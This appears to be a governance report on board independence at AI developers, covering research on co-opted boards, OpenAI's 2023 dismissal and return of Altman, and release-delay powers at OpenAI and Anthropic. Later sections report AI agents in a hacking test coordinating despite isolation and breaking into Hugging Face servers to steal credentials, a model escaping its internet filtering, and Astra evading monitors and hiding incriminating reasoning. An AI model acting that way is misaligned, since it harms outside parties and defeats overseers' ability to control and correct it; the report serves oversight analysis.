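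"Co-opted Boards" covers companies in the S&P 500 and its sister indices for medium and small companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive, and so might owe them less, held only 35% of seats.

Co-option predicted the board's behaviour much better than independence did. When co-option was one standard deviation above average, the link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal was about two thirds weaker. For example, if a bad year raised the chance of dismissal by three percentage points on an average board, it would raise it by only one point on a board with that much more co-option. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, though their pay was not tied more closely to performance, and their companies spent more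 on buildings and equipment.

The same pattern appeared among directors who were independent in the conventional sense. Co-opted independent directors were associated with weaker monitoring, and those who had joined the board before the chief executive took office with stronger monitoring. The overall share of independent directors explained little of the difference in monitoring.

Successful chief executives stay longer and see more directors arrive, so more co-option might be a result of their success rather than a cause of weak monitoring. Coles and colleagues removed the effect of the chief executive's tenure and found similar results. They also studied the exchanges' 2002 rule changes, which required companies without a majority of independent directors to appoint new ones. Anyone who joined then was co-opted by definition. They compared these companies with others before and after the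 change and found broadly the same result. A reform meant to make boards more independent of managers may therefore have made some boards more loyal to the chief executive.

Companies often describe a dismissal as a voluntary departure, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. This measure is rough, because some of those people surely left for better jobs.

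Later research has mostly built on this measure and reached mixed conclusions. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) linked co-opted boards to more takeover defences, higher executive pay and poor financial performance. The effect was weaker at companies with better governance or more women as directors and managers. Takeover defences matter less at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder's votes already make a hostile takeover impossible.

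*Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* reviews studies for and against co-opted boards, including evidence that co-opted directors protect chief executives from dismissal. Among the favourable findings, *The bright side of co-opted boards* associates co-opted independent directors with more innovation. The proposed explanation is that managers take more worthwhile risks when they won't lose their jobs over one failure. At an AI developer, a chief executive with this protection could delay a model and accept a bad quarter, or could release a dangerous model without fearing the board.

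The measure is less informative for companies that their founders still run. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began, so every other director counts as co-opted, including those chosen by trustees he can't remove. Every outside director at SpaceX and Meta also counts as co-opted, but the founders of those companies do control the appointments. Coles and colleagues used the date of arrival as a stand-in for the chief executive's influence, and a body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust at least weakens the link between the two. At OpenAI, Adam D'Angelo is the only current outside director who joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019, and he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. His vote fits the pattern, though one case proves little.

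### What directors do in meetings

Board minutes and published votes show more directly whether directors defer. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses detailed minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government owned a large stake. About two thirds of the issues the boards discussed concerned supervising managers. Managers presented only one option on 99% of issues, and the boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time.

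The boards were active despite this apparent deference. They asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took some initiative of their own on about another 8%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive. Government ownership may have affected how these directors behaved, and eleven companies is a small sample.

Managers tend to present one option, so when they recommend an AI launch, the board may never see a version with a three-month delay or with access limited to a few customers. Directors can ask for these alternatives, but only if they realise they exist.

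Listed companies in China must publish independent directors' objections, so researchers can study individual votes. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, examined votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors voting on the same proposal, which avoids the problem that troubled companies may attract different directors. Younger directors and those with more reputation to protect were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more career opportunities and faced a lower risk of penalties from regulators.

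*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2016) is less encouraging about careers. It found that dissenters were more likely to leave the market for board seats altogether. The two studies used different samples and methods, so it is hard to say which result a dissenting director should expect.

Ma and Khanna found that independent directors at Chinese companies were more likely to dissent after the chair who was in place when they were appointed had left, and during the last 60 days before their own departure. In both situations, they had less to lose by offending the person with influence over their seat. This is some of the most direct evidence that directors act differently when they are free of the person who appointed them, though Chinese boards work under different laws and political pressures from American ones.

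### Why influence and safety are hard to measure

A count of dissenting votes can miss a director's influence. Suppose a chief executive drops a risky launch after an independent director objects over the phone. The board never votes on the launch, and the objection doesn't appear in the minutes. At another company, the directors approve every launch without asking a question. Both boards' recorded votes are all unanimous. Broughman's model also predicts unanimous votes, because a founder and an investor who know what the director prefers propose it themselves. Researchers would need the managers' original plans to tell the two boards apart, and those usually become public only when someone sues.

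Companies also choose their directors for reasons that affect the results. If start-ups add independent directors as mediators when they expect trouble, those start-ups will have more disputes than others even if the directors mediate well. Bhagat and Black faced the same problem with companies that added independent directors because profits were already poor. Studies of rule changes reduce this problem because the companies did not choose when to add directors. But what happens when a regulator forces a company to find new directors may differ from what happens when an AI developer recruits them voluntarily to reassure the public.

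The most serious problem with applying the studies of listed companies to AI is that none of them measures harm to people outside the company. They measure profits, share prices, pay, investment and dismissals. Suppose an independent director persuades the board to delay a model by three months, which costs $2 billion in revenue but prevents an accident that would have hurt thousands of people who own no shares. These studies would count the lost revenue against the board and give it no credit for preventing the accident.

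This also makes it harder to apply the work of Duchin and colleagues to AI developers. The natural explanation for the losses they found is that the outside directors made mistakes, but profits would also fall if those directors made a complicated company more careful with other people's safety. Telling these explanations apart would require data on accidents, product recalls or near misses before and after the new directors arrived.

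## OpenAI in November 2023: independent directors remove a chief executive

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Three of the four were independent by OpenAI's test, which barred them from holding equity in the business. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company has since made public many of the directors' and investors' messages, along with sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

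### The six directors

| Director | Main ties in November 2023 | Vote to dismiss Altman | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Did not vote | Chief executive again; rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president and chair of the board | Did not vote | President again, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, with equity in OpenAI | For | Lost his seat; left OpenAI in May 2024 |
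| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, an OpenAI customer and competitor | For | Kept his seat |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security | For | Lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | For | Lost her seat |

When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it said that a majority of its board was independent. Three of the four remaining directors were independent, but the board had six members that morning, and only those three were independent. They needed an executive's vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

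Toner and McCauley both had links to effective altruism, the movement Vinod Khosla later blamed for the dismissal. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The usual tests of independence don't count ties like these. The ties gave the two directors reasons to take AI risk seriously, but no reason to want more revenue for OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers have pointed out that there was also a link to a competitor, Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. That link is distant and is only weak evidence of bias.

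The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman left in March because of his AI investments. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, resigned soon afterwards, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer to run for president. By November the board had not filled any of their seats.

These vacancies made the dismissal possible. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Four of the six remaining directors voted to remove him. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed and supported Altman, he would have survived by five votes to four.

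### What the directors held against Altman

The board's announcement contained one charge, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." It gave no examples.

Much of the evidence came from Sutskever. He wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. He sent it only to them because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions. According to Piedmont Exedra, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment not conducive to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of the screenshots he used came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

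Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, not any one action, led to the vote, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. The directors' examples included:

- **ChatGPT.** Toner and McCauley learned of its launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Altman replied that it was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release, according to GeekWire.
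- **The start-up fund.** Directors believed that Altman had not been fully open about his interests in a fund that carried OpenAI's name. Field and Lopatto (2026) described this as the primary reason for the dismissal, which gives it more weight than Toner's own account does.
- **Toner's seat.** In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to resign, and that director denied having said so.

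The dispute over her seat gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone. Sutskever had also supported her removal at one point, so the four directors who voted together had not always been allies.

Another accusation was directly about safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo had included an episode of this kind, involving GPT-4 Turbo, but he later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

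McCauley's testimony explains why the directors cared so much about candour. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors," but that the structure needed leaders who kept the board informed.

Altman denied the central charge in court, saying there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

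### The WilmerHale review and the trial

OpenAI promised an independent review when Altman returned. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal for his return, chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons for removing Altman, and that the cause was a breakdown in trust. According to the summary, worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances did not prompt the decision. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The board could therefore lawfully have either kept or dismissed him.

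The finding about safety is hard to reconcile fully with Sutskever's memo. The lawyers may have meant that no dangerous product had prompted the vote, which would fit the testimony. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Zilis testified that this worried her more than anything else about the aftermath, though she is close to Musk and his lawyers represented her.

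The committee's independence is also open to question, since Altman had proposed both of its members. But Summers was not an obvious ally. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned Altman that Summers would decide his future and called the choice "too risky." Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either member's independence.

Musk sued OpenAI's leaders, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission, and the trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

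The trial therefore produced sworn evidence about the board but no findings. Musk, who owned a competing developer, chose many of the exhibits to support his case. His expert on nonprofits, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, testified that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it incomplete or unreliable information. Schizer, who was paid $1,500 an hour, was answering hypothetical questions and did not judge whether Altman had given the board such information.

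### From dismissal to return

The directors told Murati on Thursday evening that she would become interim chief executive. She called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was being removed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had put in about $13 billion. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman recalled telling the directors that this was "a terrible way to execute" their decision, and they replied that it was too late to stop it. By Friday night, Brockman and several senior researchers had resigned.

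On Saturday, within about a day of Altman's removal, Microsoft prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ him and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, including matching the staff's pay and unvested equity. That averages about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, though the actual amounts must have varied widely.

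OpenAI's directors looked for an alternative that weekend and discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Toner testified that this was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options." Sutskever opposed it, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Microsoft would probably have had to consent too, because its 2019 investment gave it approval rights over mergers.

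In a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That is a coherent position for a director of a charity, whose duty is to the charity's purpose, though it shocked people who thought of OpenAI as a company. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which Toner would be right, but did not think this was one.

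According to Fortune (2023), Murati had moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. About 500 had signed when City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* appeared. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote to the directors, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." They also asked for Taylor and Hurd as new independent directors, Mobile World Live reported. Sutskever signed too, which left three directors holding out.

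The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the sale at risk. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that it could have closed as early as December. After Altman returned, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was going ahead again.

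Meanwhile, OpenAI's investors were pressing for Altman's return. Nadella said on Monday that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*).

On Tuesday, Shear and the remaining directors negotiated with Altman, and the board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate him. Sutskever testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary," meaning a desperate last attempt.

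### The terms of the return

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Taylor and Summers joined him. OpenAI announced the following week that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer's seat.

Altman and the staff did not get everything they had wanted. He returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation into his own conduct. One of the directors who had dismissed him kept his seat, although the employees had demanded that all of them resign. The departing directors seem to have used their remaining bargaining power to keep Altman off the new board.

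Those gains were partly temporary. In March 2024, when the review ended, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also added three directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation.

Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann to Altman in a text message on the Tuesday of the crisis. According to GeekWire, Altman had asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. One was Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Microsoft's chief technology officer answered with a "strong, strong no." Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

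Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof of Microsoft's influence over a charity's board. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. GeekWire's list of Microsoft's suggestions does not include the three directors Altman proposed (Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo), and Altman kept Summers despite Smith's objection. Microsoft therefore does not seem to have picked the initial board, though it may have been able to keep someone off it. That would be a weaker power, but still an odd one for an investor with no vote. When asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem.

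### Overpowered or unprepared?

One reading is that the directors' independence worked and was then overpowered. Three directors with no equity helped dismiss the industry's best-known chief executive while his company was growing fast and its shares were about to be sold at a very high price.

Sutskever's role complicates this reading. The three outsiders could not have acted without him, and he was an executive with a large financial stake, which he estimated at about $7 billion by 2026, according to ABC7 News. The director who did most to start the dismissal would therefore have failed nearly every test of independence. He testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend. If so, his change of mind had little to do with money.

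Another reading is that the directors' methods were at fault. Toner acknowledged that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or asked any investor or customer for a view. It did not occur to Sutskever to check Murati's accounts with the people they concerned. He called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation for the dismissal and called the directors' handling of it "amateur city," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

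The directors were justified in keeping the plan from Altman until the vote, since they thought he would defeat them if he found out. But they prepared badly for what followed. They had little ready for Friday afternoon, when employees wanted to know what he had done, and they failed to keep the support of Murati, their choice of successor. She had supplied much of the evidence, yet she soon wanted him back and testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted."

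These readings are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. The pressure on the board would have been severe however well it had prepared, but its silence made it easier for staff to believe there was no good reason for the dismissal. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telling employees there had been "an evil coup." The directors said almost nothing to counter that claim.

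### Trust and safety

Some people conclude that because the dispute was about trust, it offers little evidence about whether directors will put safety ahead of profit. Toner wrote after leaving that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023), and WilmerHale reached the same conclusion.

The vote did not show whether the directors would have stopped a profitable model that they thought was dangerous, because they did not face that choice. But trust in the chief executive is harder to separate from safety at an AI developer than at most companies. If a chief executive misstates whether a model has been through a safety review, directors may approve a release that they would otherwise have delayed. Murati's testimony, if accurate, describes that kind of misstatement, though the chief executive made it to her and not to the board.

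The episode is therefore better evidence about whether directors get the information they need than about how they use it. Being independent had not helped Toner find out about ChatGPT before the public did, and she said that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things."

### Legal power, staff equity and Microsoft

The board's legal power was never in serious doubt. Altman lost his job as soon as the directors told him, and he needed their votes to get it back. Microsoft had approval rights over mergers and changes of structure, but not over the choice of chief executive, and the employees had no vote. Microsoft and the employees prevailed by threatening to deprive the charity's business of its staff, even though the directors would have remained in control of the charity.

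Microsoft made that threat much more credible. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so employees could move there and continue similar work. Without a job offer from Microsoft, 700 people would have had to look for work elsewhere or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. This is strong evidence that dependence on one investor can weaken a board even when the investor has no seat on it. Spreading the investment among several firms might not have helped, though, because other investors also wanted Altman back.

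It is less certain how much the staff's equity mattered. The share sale gave many employees a reason to sign the letter, but so did loyalty to Altman, anger at the lack of an explanation, fear that OpenAI would collapse, and seeing nearly every colleague sign. Comparing employees who owned many shares with recent hires who owned few would normally help separate these motives, but 97% of the staff signed, so there were hardly any refusals to compare.

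A single case also can't show which of these conditions was necessary. The board might have held out if it had published Sutskever's evidence on Friday, if Murati had defended the decision, or if Microsoft had waited a week. But it might still have lost, since Altman's colleagues were resigning before Microsoft had offered them anything. His return also doesn't show that independent directors always lose to a popular chief executive, because the same vote could have ended differently at a developer with a different owner and no share sale pending.

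## Authority to delay or stop a model release

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, managers ordinarily decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's rules now let a committee of the nonprofit's board halt a release. Anthropic's policy requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in only one kind of case.

### How OpenAI decides

Before OpenAI releases a model, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments, first judges how dangerous the model could be and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company's leadership approves or rejects those recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. According to Stokel-Walker, chief executive Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough.

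The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model's safeguards or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The agreement also calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.

OpenAI has not published that contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether each release waits for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. If the test results for a Thursday launch reached the committee's part-time members on Tuesday and they hadn't finished reading by Thursday, the launch would wait under the first arrangement but go ahead under the second.

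The extent of the committee's power over models still in development is also unclear. Its remit covers "model development and deployment," so the approval right may apply to training and testing, but the agreement mentions halting only for releases. This gap matters because a model can do harm before its release.

OpenAI's published policies don't settle these questions. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework still did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest risk category, but had not done so when it placed its Astra model in that category.

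A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company complies with California and EU law. OpenAI says the two policies work together. Not For Private Gain calls the newer one watered down because it mostly covers models that outsiders can use and omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the newer policy, which may make it easier for the company to drop the stricter promises in the older one.

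In November 2026, OpenAI added a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

### How Anthropic decides

At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. According to Sharma, the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans based on it are acceptable.

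The exception is when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its model adds relatively little to the risks other developers' models pose anyway. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report.

Suppose a new model could help criminals write malware, and Anthropic's safeguards would stop most but not all of them. Three competitors already sell models that are about as capable. Managers could argue that if Anthropic held the model back, it would lose customers and protect almost no one. Competition makes this argument especially tempting because every developer can point to the others, so it makes sense to require people outside management to approve the release.

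This is also a rare case in which the trustees have a direct say over a model. But someone has to judge how heavily a report relies on the argument. If managers write the report and treat the comparison with competitors as a minor point, the board and the Trust may never vote. Sharma thinks investors should ask who makes sure Anthropic gets the required approvals, and what happens if managers, directors and trustees disagree.

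In other cases, the board would have to use its general authority over the chief executive. A majority could order him to delay a model and dismiss him if he refused. Anthropic's safety and risk committee helps oversee models, but its role is weaker than that of OpenAI's committee, which has explicit power to halt a release.

### What directors have delayed since 2023

OpenAI's committee, created in May 2024, could at first only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee later that year. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would receive regular reports on later models.

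Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said in November 2025 that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

Kolter testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that nobody had pushed back.

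Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that independent directors at an AI developer have slowed a release. He was describing the committee he chairs, but he testified under oath, and a group that often criticises OpenAI accepts his account. The evidence is still limited because the quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the reasons for the delays or their length. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month hold on OpenAI's main product. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that its requests were easy to meet.

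There is no public record of the committee refusing a release outright, or of Anthropic's board or Trust delaying or refusing one. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in spring 2026, giving access only to selected users. It released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Public accounts credit the company and its founders with the decision, and it is not known whether the directors played any part.

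### Who ordered OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 AI agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the break-in. On June 27 they connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in. Not For Private Gain, which sets out this timeline, found no public information on whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier problems. The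 power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. The statement uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who ordered the pause or mention the committee.

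Managers explained the decision in public. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' abilities got ahead of safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account of the new safeguards. Managers therefore probably made the decision, but the committee could have asked for the pause or approved it privately.

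Under the August rules, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams must pause a training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It makes sense for employees to have the power to stop work in an emergency, because no board committee could meet that quickly. Directors are better placed to decide whether the work should resume.

According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it first judged that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and reports that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. The committee exists to review decisions like releasing such a model, but OpenAI doesn't say in the overview who approved the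 release.

A second pause followed within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to an incident on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it off the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Neither the news coverage nor OpenAI's earlier statements establish who ordered the pause.

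The committee does not appear to have commented publicly on either incident, though OpenAI said it would oversee the Hugging Face investigation. The closest a member has come is a statement Christiano published when he joined the committee, six days after Astra's release. He wrote that recent incidents suggested the danger of AI agents undermining human control was "not just a theoretical possibility." He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders took the problem.

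### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI told Fortune that it had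 found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied wrongdoing and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They wrote that Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes, and that Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members and senior executives.

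The researchers' warning matters to directors, whoever is right about the dismissals. In 2023, OpenAI's independent directors learned much of what they knew about Altman from two executives. If employees now think that talking to a director or an outside evaluator could get them fired, the committee will depend more on what managers choose to report.

The committee is not known to have replied publicly, and outsiders lack the evidence to judge what it did. Its silence doesn't show that it sided with the managers, because its proceedings are confidential, lawyers usually advise against commenting on dismissals, and it may have questioned managers privately.

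### What directors need besides independence

Even a director with no ties to OpenAI would have needed to hear about the warning signs in June to stop the Hugging Face tests. Kolter's access to the Group board's papers would not have helped if managers had left those signs out of them. OpenAI could address this by sending the most serious alerts to the committee as well as to staff.

Directors also need staff to read the material. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business, although it had hired staff to make grants. The Foundation can borrow employees from OpenAI Group, but they would be reviewing the work of managers they may later have to work for again. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic"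 about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff.

Even with good staff, someone on the committee has to know which questions to ask. In one of OpenAI's tests, an earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. A director without technical training might find that reassuring and not ask whether Astra had recognised the test. The question is especially important because OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Kolter and Christiano can ask such questions without help.

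Directors must also be able to keep their seats after an unpopular decision. California's agreement requires the Foundation to notify the attorney general before it makes a material change to the committee's authority, but not before it replaces the committee's members. The rest of the Foundation's board could presumably leave the committee's powers intact and give its seats to more agreeable directors.

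### The cost of a 90-day delay

Directors with all these advantages may still approve a release if the company can't afford to wait. Sharma proposes that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. He chose 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every pause.

The figures below are for an imaginary developer that expects its new model to bring in $2.5 billion over those 90 days.

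| Cash over 90 days | Launch on time | Launch delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Income from existing products | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Income from the new model | $2.5 billion | $0 |
| Computing bills | −$11 billion | −$11 billion |
| Staff and other costs | −$4 billion | −$4 billion |
| Refunds to customers who were promised the model | $0 | −$0.2 billion |
| Extra testing and payments to keep staff | $0 | −$0.1 billion |
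| Change in cash | −$0.5 billion | −$3.3 billion |

The delay costs $2.8 billion, mostly because the developer has reserved computing power that it has to pay for either way. The developer could recover part of the loss by using the idle chips for research or renting them out. Some customers would also wait for the model, so part of the income would arrive later.

A 90-day delay would leave a developer that starts with $10 billion in cash with $6.7 billion. One that starts with $3 billion would run out before the 90 days were over, and its directors would have to ask investors for more money while explaining why the model is late. Both boards have the same legal power to wait, but only the first can use it without a financial crisis. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November, so a delay of this size would probably not threaten its survival, and its directors would have to worry more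 about the share price.

Sharma's test also asks the board to settle several questions before a dispute begins:

1. Who can order a pause, and what evidence triggers one?
2. What has to change before work resumes?
3. Who can override the pause? Sharma wants that person named and the reasons recorded before the release.
4. What will the company tell investors about the missed revenue, and will executives lose their bonuses over it?
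5. What happens to managers who release the model anyway?

A bonus that depends on this year's revenue gives the chief executive a financial reason to argue against delaying a model release. The board could calculate the bonus as if a safety pause had not reduced revenue, but managers might then be tempted to blame an ordinary engineering delay on safety.

### Whether commitments wear away

A company may also weaken its rules before anyone needs them. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discusses with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The worry is that commercial pressure can erode a governance structure without anyone openly abolishing it. A company that needs money might offer investors slightly better terms, recruit directors who understand growth, and replace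 a strict promise with a flexible one. Each step can look reasonable, and the people who would have objected to the next one may have left by then.

OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. The company replaced its no-equity rule for independent directors with a looser standard that its own board applies. But pressure from the attorneys general helped keep the nonprofit in control, and their agreements secured the safety committee's powers. Erosion of these safeguards is therefore not inevitable, though in this case officials with legal authority were needed to resist it.

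### Outside evaluators

Gadinis (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, argues that Anthropic is strong at writing rules and explaining its decisions but weaker at monitoring its own failures. He points to Enron, Lehman Brothers and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders did. An outside evaluator that examines the models and reports what it finds gives directors a source of information other than managers.

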